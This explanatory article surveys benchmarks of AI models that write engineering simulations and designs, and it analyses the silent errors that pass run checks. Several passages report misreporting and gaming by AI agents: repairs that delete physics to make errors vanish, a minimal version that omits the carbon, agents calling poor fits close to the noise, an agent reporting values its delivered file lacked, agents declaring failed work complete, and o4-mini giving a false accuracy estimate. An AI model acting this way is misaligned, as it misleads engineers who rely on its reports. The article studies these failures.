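The benchmark, MooseBench, contains 220 requests, nearly half of them about heat conduction. The rest cover elastic and plastic deformation, flow through porous ground, and the evolution of microstructures in materials. An expert wrote a reference file for each request.

When models wrote the files directly, the most common problem was boundary conditions, which were imperfect in 56% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 60% for GPT-5.4 and 66% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Missing or extra terms affected 25 to 40% of cases, and wrong coefficients affected 35 to 45%. Initial conditions were wrong in only about 1% of cases.

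The main experiment compared two kinds of feedback. In the first, the model received the error log from MOOSE and repaired its file. In the second, the model listed the physics it thought the user wanted, and the checking program then reported where the file differed from that list. Both used the same supporting software to fill in routine details such as a default mesh. The final scores measure how closely each file matches the expert's reference, which the models never received.

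| Model | Feedback | Ran, score 0.85 or more | Ran, score below 0.85 | Did not run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Execution only | 43.2% | 40.0% | 16.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Equations | 60.0% | 31.4% | 8.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Execution only | 42.3% | 40.0% | 17.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | Equations | 56.8% | 30.0% | 13.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Execution only | 35.0% | 39.1% | 25.9% |
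| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Equations | 60.0% | 27.7% | 12.3% |

By this measure, about half of the files that ran had the wrong physics with execution-only repair, and about a third still did with equation feedback.

A file counted as having run if MOOSE exited normally, began solving before any error appeared, or went two seconds without an error, so some of these files might have failed later.

Repairing a file using only execution errors as a guide can also damage it. If an object refers to an undefined material property, the quickest way to remove the error is to delete the object. In one elasticity problem, the model deleted the stress terms, and the score fell from 0.61 to zero. In another case, the repair removed two of the three boundary conditions from a nearly correct file, and its score fell from 0.90 to 0.41.

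In a small side experiment, Song and colleagues told DeepSeek V4 Flash to write a minimal version that would run if the full problem was difficult. The number of files that ran rose from 4 to 16 out of 20. One request concerned carbon soaking into a hot steel part, but the version that ran left out the carbon. An agent whose harness accepts anything that runs is under similar pressure to simplify the problem, even without such an instruction.

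It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the equation check, because listing the intended physics first also helps. In a separate test without the supporting software, the list alone raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's mean score from 0.744 to 0.800, and checking the file against the list added only 0.016. The check helped DeepSeek V4 Flash more. Its mean score rose from 0.599 to 0.668 with the list alone, and to 0.782 with both the list and the check.

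Equation feedback improved the terms and boundary conditions, but the coefficient score fell for all three models, from 0.745 to 0.633 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The headline figures don't show this drop. Some of it may be an artefact. In one example that the paper traces, a diffusivity failed its check because the program read it as text instead of a number.

### What the score leaves out

The score covers the structure of the equations but not the mesh, the convergence of the solver or agreement with measurements, so it could not have caught the mesh error in the Sleipner A analysis.

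The score can also miss wrong coefficients deep inside a chain of material definitions. Song and colleagues ran 30 pairs of simulations, each with a correct file and an altered copy, and all of them converged. Structural changes lowered the score, but wrong coefficients could leave it near 1 even when the computed field changed noticeably.

A second score, for material values and coefficients, could be calculated for 176 files, of which 32 had sound structure but poor values. The main score would probably also not detect the missing density in the graphene study's methane equation, since the equation has the same type of term acting on the same variable with or without it.

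The scoring may also count correct files as wrong. In one MooseBench problem, three chemicals react in a tube, and the reference has six boundary conditions, which must include four that set zero flow. A file that omits those four encodes the same physics, because zero flow is the default, but it is unclear from the paper's scoring rules whether it would pass. Some of the boundary "errors" may therefore be harmless, so the 39 to 40% figure is best treated as rough.

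The most important limit is that ordinary users have no expert's reference. The checking program then compares the input file with the model's own list of the intended physics, so the score measures only whether the two agree. If the model misreads "cooled by air" as "held at the temperature of the air", both the list and the file contain the mistake, and the check passes. A user could catch this by reading the list before the model writes any code, which is much easier than reading the input file, but Song and colleagues did not test that.

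The method also needs software whose objects correspond to terms of an equation. Song and colleagues got encouraging results with it on small sets of problems in four other packages. However, OpenFOAM, a widely used program for fluid flow, does not expose its equations in this form.

### Stronger models and silent errors

Comparing the results of simulations as well as their structure avoids some of these limits. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues, 2026) compares both. In its benchmark, MecEng, language models have to create simulation models of machines made of bodies joined by springs, hinges and sliders. It has 50 tasks with rigid bodies, such as pendulums, simple vehicles and a Newton's cradle. Each task has 20 versions with different numbers, for a total of 1,000 tests per language model.

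Each test runs the generated program and an expert's program with the same numbers. To pass, the generated program must have the same bodies and joints as the expert's, connected in the same way and with the same properties, and its computed motion must agree almost exactly with the expert's. The language model must also have picked the right components from a menu at the start. The numerical solver's settings come from the expert's program, so the benchmark does not test whether the model can choose them.

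| | Solver did not finish | Finished but failed a check | Finished with the wrong motion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best eight open-weight models (average) | 9.9% | 17.1% | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.1% | 12.9% | 7.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.3% | 8.3% | 3.6% |

(Open-weight models are those whose parameters anyone can download. The last column is part of the middle one.)

Gerstmayr and colleagues report the middle column as hard-to-detect errors. That count is somewhat strict because it includes programs that produced the correct motion but differed from the expert's in some other way. The last column is closer to what a user would call a wrong answer.

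The two proprietary models failed far less often than the open-weight models, but a larger share of their failures were silent, meaning that the solver finished despite the error. This happened in about 63% of the open-weight models' failed tests, 92% of GPT-5.2's and 97% of Claude Opus 4.8's. A successful run is therefore weaker evidence of a correct simulation than it may seem, because checking for one catches many of the open-weight models' mistakes but almost none of the proprietary models'.

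In early 2025, by contrast, getting the software to accept the commands at all was a large part of the problem. *FEABench* (Mudur, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on operating COMSOL Multiphysics, a commercial finite element program. With the best method, 88% of the generated commands ran. Most attempts still did not solve the whole problem, so the benchmark gave credit for partial progress. Mudur and colleagues already warned that commands can run without matching the request, for example when they use the wrong physical units.

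In MecEng's harder tasks, the language model first creates flexible parts as 3D geometry with a mesh and then assembles them. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 65.4% of these tasks and GPT-5.2 in 59.6%. Most failures came from errors in the parts' geometry, such as a bevel on the wrong edge.

Many models made the same assembly error when standing a table on the floor. The table's origin was at the centre of its top plate, so it had to be raised by the height of the feet plus half the thickness of the plate. The models raised it by the height of the feet alone, which left the feet slightly below the floor.

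### Factory models that pass a build-and-run check

*Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira, 2026) tested newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on discrete-event simulation. This kind of simulation follows parts through a factory and jumps from one event to the next, such as a machine finishing a part or an operator going on a break. Engineers use it to estimate output, waiting times and how busy each machine or person will be. Because it has no mesh or differential equation, the test shows whether silent failures occur only in finite element work.

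The agents worked alone on 18 tasks, ranging from a single machine to published production lines. In most attempts, the harness checked that the simulator could build the finished model and complete a short run without an error, stall or deadlock. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira then ran each model 100 times and compared it with a reference model. Output and utilisation had to agree within 5%, and queue lengths and waiting times within 15%.

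Of 243 attempts, 207 produced a valid model, 6 ran out of their token budget, and the other 30 were silent failures. The build-and-run check was active in 216 attempts and blocked none of them.

| What went wrong | Attempts |
| --- | --- |
| Operator counted as busy during a break | 15 |
| Demand doubled a second time | 9 |
| Wrong unit of time | 3 |
| A priority rule that nobody asked for | 2 |
| Forklift handling that differed from the request | 1 |

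Half of the failures were the same mistake on one task. Two stations shared an operator, and the agent stopped the stations for the break but not the operator. If the break interrupted work on a part, the simulation kept counting the operator as busy. It therefore put the operator's utilisation at 94% instead of 88%, although the output and queues were correct. A manager using the simulation to decide whether to hire another operator would have had the wrong figure.

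The result in the second row is partly due to the request, which said that demand had doubled even though the supplied model already included the increase. The agents doubled demand again in all nine attempts at this task. They asked no questions in any of the tasks, although they did report their assumptions. In two of the attempts with a wrong time unit, the agent read minutes as hours. Both times it found the best way to distribute buffer space along the line but reported an output 60 times too low.

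Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira planted 45 defects in correct models to find out what a build-and-run check can detect. The check rejected four, all missing connections that stopped a closed line. Models that sent parts to the wrong machine or had wrong capacities or units still built and ran. Comparison with the reference models caught 32.

They also wrote eight checks that test a model's behaviour without a reference. One tests whether items disappear, and another tests whether the average number of items in the system equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time an item spends there (Little's law). Together the checks flagged 16 of the 30 silent failures and raised false alarms on 21 of the 207 valid models.

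This result makes the checks look better than they are, because Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira wrote them after seeing the failures. A single check, that nobody works at a stopped station, raised 15 of the 16 flags. The remaining flag caught a model with the wrong time unit, but only by coincidence, because the test run was short. None of the checks detected the doubled demand, the added rule or the wrong units themselves, because those models are coherent but describe a different factory.

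### When the reference is wrong

All of these measurements depend on references written by people, which can also contain mistakes. Gerstmayr and colleagues manually checked the tasks that the best proprietary models had failed, and had to correct task descriptions and expert programs several times. They report that the best model exposed roughly as many human errors as it makes itself on the rigid-body tasks. Checking only the tasks where a strong model disagrees with the reference probably favours that model a little, because this misses any mistakes that the model and the expert share.

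The factory study found an error in a published model. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira gave Claude Opus 5.5 a description of a workshop that welds parts of offshore wind turbine foundations. In a published model of the workshop built by experts, each foundation took 4.84 working days. In three models that Claude wrote from scratch in Python, each took 5.11 to 5.14 days, about 6% longer.

Three independent runs were unlikely to contain the same mistake, so Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira checked the published model stage by stage. They found that the model reserved the crane in the wrong part of the building while workers fitted certain pieces. The corrected model gives a time of 4.98 ± 0.06 days. The agent then built nine new models from a corrected description, and all of their results were within 0.4% of that figure.

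The agreement is not fully independent evidence, because one of the people who had built the published model prepared the corrected description, which also brought two other handling rules into line with that model. The results from before the correction may be more informative. The agent had also built six models in the study's own simulator, which gave results from 4.86 to 5.12 days. Some of the results closest to the published figure came from runs in which the agent said it had only approximated some of the workshop's rules.

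## Models that match the data for the wrong reasons

Without an expert's reference, an engineer can still compare a model with measurements of the real device. If some of the model's values are unknown, the engineer calibrates the model by adjusting them until its output matches the measurements. Matching measurements is much harder than finishing a run, but physically different models can match the same data.

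Frochte and Schmidt (2026), in *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*, give a simple example in which two linked parts move as one and friction acts on only one of them. The simulated motion is the same whichever part has the friction, so nobody can tell from recordings of the motion which part it is. This matters when someone redesigns one of the parts, because the friction may or may not change with it.

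### Sixteen AI suppliers

Frochte and Schmidt copied how companies buy models of devices. A client gives a supplier, usually an engineering office, a description of the device and some measurements, and accepts the model if it matches the measurements closely enough. In the study, the suppliers were agents based on sixteen language models.

The agents wrote their models in Modelica, an open language for describing physical systems, using only components from its standard library, such as masses, springs and resistors. Each component contains its own equations. Connecting two electrical components sets their voltages equal and makes the currents sum to zero, and mechanical connections work the same way, so no energy appears or disappears at a connection. Each agent chose the components, wrote a program to fit their values, and decided when to stop.

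| System | What made it difficult |
| --- | --- |
| Mass on a spring | The description does not mention a damper |
| Sled on a spring | The description does not mention friction |
| Electric motor with a flywheel | The effect of one property, the inductance, almost disappears in the sensor noise |
| Battery-driven drive train | The output speed slowly falls during long runs, for a reason the agent must find |
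| Switching magnet | It is a real device with no known correct model |

For the first four systems, Frochte and Schmidt generated the measurements from a hidden model and added random noise. They told the agents how large the noise was. The magnet's measurements came from a laboratory.

They then graded the deliveries in layers:

1. Conformance: the model compiles and uses only permitted components.
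2. Parameters: the fitted values agree with independently known ones.
3. Behaviour: the output matches the measurements.
4. Physical invariant: the model obeys a conservation law.
5. Reading: an expert judges whether someone could reuse the model for a modified device. Only seven magnet models went through this.

For the simulated systems, the behaviour layer divides the model's root-mean-square error by the noise level, σ. Even a perfect model scores about 1, because it cannot predict random noise. If a model has a systematic error b, its mean squared error is σ² + b². A model passes if its score is no higher than √2, or about 1.41, which means its systematic error is no larger than the noise.

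Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol passed conformance and behaviour on all four simulated systems in every attempt. Seven of the sixteen language models never got close to the noise level and did not continue past three tasks. The other nine made 138 attempts on the simulated systems, of which 85 passed. Each task had only three to five attempts, so a perfect record is limited evidence of reliability. Three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 29%.

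### A motor that creates energy

One of the passing models describes a physically impossible motor, which puts out more energy than it takes in. In the drive train, a battery feeds an electric motor that turns a braked shaft through a gear, and sensors record the battery current and the shaft speed. An agent based on Qwen3.8, the smallest open-weight language model in the study, produced a model whose error was 1.03 times the noise on all four experiments the agent had received, including one it was not allowed to use for fitting. The model also passed five experiments that no agent had seen. But over the 20 seconds of the first experiment, the simulated motor took in 32.9 kJ of electrical energy and delivered 62.1 kJ of mechanical energy.

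The error is in the coupling, the part of the motor model that converts electrical power into mechanical power. A motor turning at speed ω generates a voltage k_e·ω that opposes the battery, and a current i through the motor produces a torque k_t·i. Electrical power is voltage times current, and mechanical power is torque times speed:

P_el = k_e · ω · i

P_mech = k_t · i · ω

P_mech / P_el = k_t / k_e

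The coupling neither stores nor loses energy, because other components account for the heat in the windings and the friction. The two powers must therefore be equal, so k_e = k_t. The library's coupling component guarantees this by using one constant in both equations. The agent instead rebuilt the coupling from a voltage source, a torque source and two multipliers, all of which the rules allowed, and fitted the two constants separately, getting k_e = 0.614 and k_t = 1.158. The value of k_t is correct to within 1%, but it is about 1.89 times k_e, so the coupling delivers almost twice the energy it receives.

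The measurements could not expose this because of the equation for the current:

L · di/dt = U − R·i − k_e·ω

Here U is the battery voltage, R the resistance and L the inductance. If all three and k_e are multiplied by the same factor, the factor cancels and the current stays the same. The torque k_t·i then stays the same too, and so does the speed. The following made-up example halves the electrical values of a motor running at constant speed:

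| | Correct motor | Electrical values halved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Battery voltage U | 110 V | 55 V |
| Resistance R | 0.5 Ω | 0.25 Ω |
| k_e | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| k_t | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Speed ω | 100 rad/s | 100 rad/s |
| Current (U − k_e·ω)/R | 20 A | 20 A |
| Torque k_t·i | 20 N m | 20 N m |
| Electrical power into the coupling | 1,000 × 2 = 2,000 W | 1,000 W |
| Mechanical power out | 2,000 W | 2,000 W |

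The sensors record only current and speed, which are the same in both columns. A longer experiment, a different brake load or a more precise sensor would not distinguish the two columns. Using a single constant for k_e and k_t removes the ambiguity, because halving k_e would also halve k_t, and the speed would no longer match.

In the delivered model, the battery voltage, resistance and inductance were all too low by a factor of about 1.87. A data sheet or a voltmeter on the battery would have revealed this. A power balance needs neither, because it compares two numbers inside the model, and it takes only one simulation. The model draws the right current at a little over half the right voltage, so an engineer who used it to size the battery would choose one with far too little energy.

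This kind of error was rare in the study. Frochte and Schmidt applied the power balance to all 68 conforming models that contained a motor, and only this one had two different constants. Sixty-four of the models used the library's coupling, and the other four had a rebuilt one. Frochte and Schmidt added the check after the earlier layers had passed or misjudged a delivery, so one in 68 is a poor guide to how often energy-creating models occur elsewhere.

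### What the passing models disagreed about

The 27 drive-train models that passed used at least thirteen different arrangements of components. That number exaggerates the physical variety, because many of the differences, such as whether the motor and its load are one rotating mass or two, do not affect the output. Apart from the faulty coupling, the passing models represent friction in two physically different ways. Friction rises with speed in the hidden model but is constant in some of the delivered models.

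Both explanations fit the data because the speed stayed within 15% of its average after the start. The speed-dependent friction therefore varied by less than 3 N m, while the brake applied 50 to 600 N m. More data can resolve this ambiguity, unlike the one in the split constant. A careful statistical comparison already favours the right explanation, and slowing the drive almost to a standstill would clearly distinguish the two, though it would take about four times the current.

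For the sled, the passing models diverged widely outside the measured range. On the experiment held back from fitting, the 19 passing models had errors of 1.03 to 1.23 times the noise. When Frochte and Schmidt tripled the forces, the errors ranged from 1.01 to 1,035 times the noise. The measurements had barely constrained the ratio of static to sliding friction, which probably explains much of this spread.

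They also changed the devices, for example by making the mass 50% heavier, and made the same change in the delivered models. All 39 passing models of the mass on a spring and the motor with a flywheel stayed within the limit, but only 6 of the 19 sled models did. For comparison, they fitted a purely mathematical model, with no mass or spring in it, to the measurements of the mass on a spring. It passed the behaviour layer, but its error on the changed devices was at least 274 times the noise. When its coefficients were converted into a mass, a spring and a damper, it predicted the behaviour of the changed devices as well.

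On the magnet, a model had to reproduce nine features, such as closing times and peak speeds, each within a stated tolerance. Fourteen of 35 attempts succeeded, but so did five of the seven models whose behaviour the builder of the device rated "not good". The builder also read seven models without knowing which language model had written each one. Two of these, written by Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, behaved about equally well. Claude's model described the iron parts by their actual shapes and dimensions, and the builder would adapt it to a new geometry. Kimi's model used fitted lengths and areas that matched no dimension of the device and counted one air gap twice, so the builder would have to refit it. These judgements come from one expert.

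### Poor fits delivered anyway

Most of the failures were much easier to detect. Of the conforming models of the simulated systems, 48 failed the behaviour layer. Two of these files still contained the starting values instead of the fitted ones. For one of them, the agent reported values within 0.1% of the right answer, but the file it delivered had an error 750 times the noise.

Forty of the other 46 already exceeded the limit on the data the agent had used for fitting. Their median error was 3.6 times the noise. The agents could have noticed this by dividing their error by the noise level, since the task stated that level and nearly all of them reported their errors. In 23 of the 40 cases, the agent mentioned in its report an error above the noise or a limitation of the model's structure. In another 11, the agent described the fit as close to the noise, including one case where the error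 was 0.858 A and the noise was 0.5 A. All 40 came from language models that reached the noise level on another system, so general inability does not explain them.

A hidden assumption about the input explains many of these failures. The agents received the applied force as samples every 0.05 seconds and had to decide how it varied in between. Joining the samples with straight lines turns a sudden push into a short ramp, which delays it. On the first fitting experiment, even the correct values then gave errors of 2.1 times the noise for the mass on a spring and 6.2 times for the sled. The fitting program compensated by choosing wrong values. On these two systems, 17 of the 22 models that failed on their own fitting data came from runs that used straight lines, and none of the 38 passing models did.

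This assumption led different language models to nearly the same wrong answer. Eight sled models, produced by language models from four companies, had a mass about 2.5% too low, and two of the masses agreed to four significant figures. In the factory study, agreement among independent runs had correctly pointed to a mistake in a published model, but the sled results show that it can also come from a shared assumption.

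The original task gave the noise level but did not say how close a fit had to be. Frochte and Schmidt therefore repeated three combinations of language model and task that had often failed, this time stating a limit on the error. With the limit stated, 13 of 24 runs passed, compared with none of nine new runs with the original instructions. The agent compared its errors with the limit in 23 of the 24 runs, and no report described errors above the limit as close to the noise. But every run that passed also used something other than straight lines to reconstruct the force. Stating the limit made the agents acknowledge a bad fit but gave them no information about its cause. The improvement may be smaller for other combinations, because these three were chosen for their earlier failures.

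### Neural networks that replace the solver

A Modelica model has named parts, so a reviewer can find the coupling and check the power going through it. This is much harder with a surrogate, a neural network trained to imitate a solver. To make one for car aerodynamics, engineers run the solver on hundreds of car shapes, then train a network to predict the pressure and friction at each point on a car's surface from its shape. Training adjusts the network's internal weights until its predictions are close to the solver's results. Adding up the predicted forces gives the drag. A solver can take hours for one car, while a trained surrogate takes seconds or less. For a process that changes over time, the network predicts the next state from the current one, then uses that prediction as its next input, so errors can accumulate.

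An ordinary network's predictions don't have to conserve mass or energy. Closely matching the data seldom guarantees that they will, according to *Parametric Matrix Models for Emulation in Nuclear and Many-Body Physics* (2026), because processes with different conservation laws can produce the same data. *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models from Imposed Structure* (2026) describes a small-scale version of the motor's error. When the rate of energy loss in a learned simulator could take either sign, training produced a slightly negative rate for a system without losses, so the simulated system gained energy.

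*Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates for Vehicle Aerodynamics* (Nerrise, Busch and colleagues, 2026) tested five surrogates, all trained on 436 variations of one saloon-like car, on four other sets of vehicles. The table gives the pressure errors of GeoTransolver, which was the most accurate of the five on the original kind of car, with an error of 3.7%. A surrogate that predicted zero pressure everywhere would have an error of 100%.

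| Test vehicles | Error without retraining | Error after retraining on ten of their simulations | Error on the original cars after retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Other road cars | 127% | 20.5% | 19.9% |
| SUVs | 84.5% | 8.1% | 23.6% |
| Simple test bodies (Ahmed) | 98.8% | 14.8% | 22.6% |
| Simple test bodies (Windsor) | 74.4% | 24.4% | 22.3% |

GeoTransolver's average drag error was 0.8% on the original cars and 199% on the SUVs. After scaling all vehicles to the same length, Nerrise and colleagues found that a typical SUV was almost as close in shape to its nearest training car as a typical unseen car of the original kind was. But the SUV simulations used a different solver, a different turbulence model, a quarter-scale vehicle and faster air, so the large errors combine the effects of new shapes and new physical conditions. The conditions behind a surrogate's training data are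 hidden assumptions in its predictions unless the surrogate takes them as inputs or its documentation states them.

*CarBench* (2025) isolates the effect of shape better, because its cars all come from one dataset. Surrogates trained on estate cars and fastbacks and tested on saloons had an error of about 17%, the paper's best result on an unfamiliar body type. That is much lower than the errors without retraining in the table, but still large for a designer comparing two similar cars.

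Retraining on just ten simulations reduced GeoTransolver's drag error on the SUVs from 199% to 1.8%, but a new network trained only on those ten simulations had an error of about 1%. Across all five surrogates, retraining was more accurate than training from scratch in only 17 of 40 comparisons of pressure and surface friction. Retraining also made the surrogates less accurate on the original cars, though Nerrise and colleagues largely prevented this by including some of the original simulations in the retraining data. With that method, GeoTransolver's pressure error was 8.2% on the SUVs and 5.7% on the original cars.

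Koehler and Thuerey (2025) give a stronger reply in *Neural Emulator Superiority*. They trained networks only on a low-accuracy solver's results and found that the networks could match a high-accuracy reference more closely than the solver did. This may happen because a network fails to learn some of the solver's numerical errors, or because its own errors accumulate more slowly. So a surrogate can be more accurate than its training data, although they claim this only for particular operating conditions.

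Engineers can also build physical laws into the network. *FluxNet* (2026) describes a network that predicts how much of a conserved quantity moves between neighbouring cells. Whatever leaves one cell enters another, so the total cannot change. Huang and Greenberg (2025), in *Geometric and Physical Constraints Synergistically Enhance Neural PDE Surrogates*, tested built-in physical laws and symmetries on two fluid-flow problems and found that both consistently improved accuracy.

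Correcting the output afterwards is a less reliable way to teach a network physics. In *Hard conservation correctors can hide a degrading model when training autoregressive emulators*, Chapman, Schreck and Sha (2026) trained a surrogate for the global atmosphere with a correction that rescaled its predicted rain and snow to balance the world's water budget. The corrected output balanced almost perfectly throughout, while the network's own prediction of total precipitation went from 4.0% too low to 19.8% too low and the correction grew from 2.4% to 24.1%.

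The cause is the same kind of cancellation as in the motor. The correction replaces the predicted precipitation P with

P_corrected = Q · P / total(P)

where Q is the total that the water budget requires. If the network doubles P everywhere, total(P) doubles as well and the corrected result stays the same. Chapman and colleagues had compared only the corrected output with the training data, so nothing in that comparison kept the network's own total near the right value.

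The corrected total remained accurate, and Chapman and colleagues did not find that the forecasts got worse. But because the correction guaranteed a balanced water budget, the balance was no longer evidence that the network had learned the physics. They fixed the drift by comparing the uncorrected output with the data and penalising its imbalance, which brought the correction below 1% within one more round of training. They recommend tracking the size of the correction as well as the balance of the corrected output.

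## Generated designs tested against their requirements

A new design hasn't been built yet, so engineers have no measurements to compare it with and test it against its requirements instead. These requirements often begin as general goals, such as keeping a tank of liquid at a steady temperature. Someone has to turn each goal into a measurable limit before engineers can score the design with a simulator or a physical test.

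The tank is one of 101 tasks in EngDesign, a benchmark from *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) that covers nine fields of engineering. The language model has to design a controller that adjusts the steam heating the tank. Its design must meet four limits:

- When the target temperature changes, the tank overshoots the new target by at most 10%.
- The temperature settles within 150 seconds.
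- The gain margin is at least 7 dB, meaning that the controller could react about 2.2 times as strongly before the temperature began to swing without dying down.
- The phase margin is at least 60°, which leaves a similar allowance for extra delay.

The model first has to use a measured curve to work out how the tank's temperature responds to a change in the steam. The temperature stays constant for a delay θ, then approaches its final value with a time constant τ. The curve reaches 28.3% of the final value at 23 s and 63.2% at 36 s. Those points come at θ + τ/3 and θ + τ, so τ = 1.5 × (36 − 23) = 19.5 s and θ = 36 − 19.5 = 16.5 s.

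Many different controllers meet the four limits. For example, (19.5s + 1)/(Ts) meets them all for any T from about 32 to 40 seconds. Because there is no single right answer to compare with, EngDesign simulates each design and measures how it behaves.

### How models scored on EngDesign

Each task has a 100-point scoring scheme and a program that tests the proposed design with software used in the field, such as a circuit simulator or a finite element program. A design must meet every requirement to pass, but it can earn points for meeting some of them. Each task also has a reference design that passes, so every task should be possible.

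Guo and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, with three attempts at each task. The table leaves out two DeepSeek models, which attempted only the tasks without images.

| Field | Tasks | Best pass rate | Model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robotics | 10 | 69% | o3, high effort |
| Structures | 13 | 50% | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Digital hardware | 17 | 47% | o4-mini, high effort |
| Signal processing | 18 | 41% | o3 |
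| Computer architecture | 5 | 40% | Several |
| Operating systems | 8 | 38% | o1 and o4-mini, high effort |
| Control | 18 | 35% | o3 |
| Mechanical systems | 7 | 29% | o3, high effort |
| Analog circuits | 5 | 0% | None passed |

The best model overall, o3, passed 34.4% of the time, and GPT-4o passed 15.7%. Their average scores were closer, at 49.0 and 36.7, because a design that misses one limit still earns points for meeting the others. A strict pass is hard partly because a design must meet every requirement. If a design had a 90% chance of meeting each of six independent requirements, it would meet all six only 53% of the time.

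The models were also inconsistent. Of the tasks that each model passed at least once, o1 passed 62% on all three attempts and Gemini 2.0 Flash passed 20%.

When Guo and colleagues gave the models their test results and asked for a better design, o3 passed almost 60% of a 71-task subset after ten rounds. None of the four models in this experiment passed an analog circuit task. The later designs did meet the limits, but a model given the acceptance test results ten times can also tune its design to that particular test.

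### Bad designs and bad grading

Guo and colleagues sorted the failures of three models by hand. Missing engineering knowledge and violations of stated limits made up roughly 55 to 67% of the errors, while arithmetic mistakes made up at most 9%.

In one robotics task, o4-mini had to use a specified search algorithm to find a path for a vehicle around obstacles. It gave a path length of 49.96 m, which is the straight-line distance from start to goal, and estimated its error at about 0.05 m. The vehicle could not have followed a straight path even on an empty map, because it had to start facing west and finish facing north, the goal lay to the west-southwest, and the vehicle's minimum turning radius was 8.

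In a structures task, o4-mini had to find the stiffest layout for a fixed amount of material. Instead, it calculated the deflection of a solid beam and divided by 0.25, because the layout could fill only a quarter of the space. This shortcut can't give the answer, because stiffness depends on where the material is. o4-mini also had to report how much of the space the layout filled and whether it was symmetric. It could answer both without optimising anything, because the limit was a quarter and the load was off-centre. Partial credit for such answers can therefore make a model look closer to a working design than it is.

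Both tasks call for a long computation that an engineer would have run as a program, but EngDesign required a written answer. These failures are therefore poor evidence about what an agent with a solver can do, although the false estimate of accuracy would be a problem whatever tools were used.

Two of the six failures that Guo and colleagues explain in detail suggest that the grading has problems too. In a control task, o4-mini worked out the formula for a controller and then divided the top and bottom of the fraction by 3.3166. Guo and colleagues call this an error that changes the strength of the controller, but the division doesn't change the fraction's value, and the formula is correct. The model may still have failed a later part of the task.

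The other case is a small wheeled robot that must reach 3 m/s, climb a 10° slope, and drive on level ground for half an hour. The model chose a mass of 15 kg, wheels 15 cm across and a gear ratio of 8. Guo and colleagues list several mistakes in its working and conclude that the design could not meet all the requirements. The figures in the task don't bear this out:

Force to climb = 15 × 9.81 × (sin 10° + 0.015 × cos 10°) ≈ 27.7 N

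Torque needed at the wheels = 27.7 × 0.075 ≈ 2.08 N m

Torque available = 0.3 × 8 = 2.40 N m

The speed and the battery also pass. Two of the listed mistakes, adding air drag and omitting a cosine, made the model's estimate of the load slightly too high, so correcting them helps the design. The design may have failed because the grading program multiplies the torque by the motor's 80% efficiency, which would leave 1.92 N m, too little for the slope. The task gives the efficiency without specifying that it applies to the torque. If so, the test relied on an unstated assumption. The true pass rates may therefore be somewhat higher than the published ones, though two examples can't show by how much.

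### Results from 2026 models

Newer models did only slightly better on EngDesign when they had to answer in text. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding LLMs in Scientific Discovery via Embodied Actions*, reran 92 of the tasks and reported average scores rather than pass rates. Each model answered once from text alone and once while able to write and run code.

| Model | All 92 tasks, text only | All 92, running code | 45 MATLAB tasks, text only | 45 MATLAB tasks, running code |
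| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48.5 | 50.5 | 45.6 | 55.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.9 | 49.4 | 48.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2 | 56.9 | 50.0 | 59.0 |

The best average score in the original study was 49.9, on a slightly different set of tasks. Running code raised all three models' scores by 7 to 10 points on the tasks that need MATLAB, a program for engineering calculations, but it lowered GPT-5.2's score on digital hardware from 84.1 to 60.9. Zhang and colleagues report better results with their own agent, which watches a simulation while it runs and can stop it early.

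*SimuVerity* (2026) tested later AI models on building working simulations in Simulink, a graphical program for modeling machines and control systems. Across six agents, 84% of runs delivered a file and 69% produced one that ran, but only 48% passed the check for a qualified engineering implementation. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best overall score, 42.9 out of 100, just ahead of GPT-5.5 with 41.7. The simulated systems scored lowest on how well they worked across their operating range and how they responded to and recovered from changes.

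The broadest of these tests is *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026), in which agents operate real engineering software. It contains 1,301 tasks in 26 programs, from drawing parts to laying out circuits. The researchers ran seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 306 of the tasks, and the best model scored 44.7 out of 100.

Some EngiWorld tasks ask for the best possible design, such as the lightest part that meets a set of constraints. A design that breaks any constraint scores zero, so an agent cannot make up for a part that fails by making it very light. Designs that meet every constraint are scored on quality. The checking programs reopen the delivered files and measure them. Gao and colleagues tested these programs on correct designs, alternative correct designs, and deliberately flawed ones. The alternative designs matter because a checker that accepts only its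 author's solution would reject good work, as may have happened with the controller in EngDesign.

Only 3.6% of runs succeeded on tasks that required several programs in sequence. Across all tasks, most failed runs either hit the turn limit or ended with the agent declaring the work complete when its files did not pass.

### What a shape leaves out

Many generated designs are shapes. Engineers can mesh and simulate a shape given as a solid model, which describes the part's exact surface. *Physics-in-the-Loop* (2026) tests whether parts generated by four models can be meshed and simulated. Of the programs written by Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 models, 96 to 98% ran and produced a part. Meshing succeeded for 76 to 88% and simulation for 81 to 87%. Gemini 3 Pro's simulation rate is higher than its meshing rate, so the rates for these later steps probably count only the parts that reached them. If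 so, 65 to 72% of attempts completed all three steps. These figures measure only whether the software could process the shape.

Even a perfect shape leaves out much of what a workshop needs, including how much each dimension may vary. A CAD model might show a 20 mm shaft in a 20 mm hole, but no machine cuts to exactly 20 mm. For a shaft that turns freely, an engineer might specify a hole between 20.000 and 20.021 mm and a shaft between 19.980 and 19.993 mm, which guarantees a gap of 0.007 to 0.041 mm. If the drawing instead allows an error of 0.1 mm on both, some pairs will rattle and others won't fit together.

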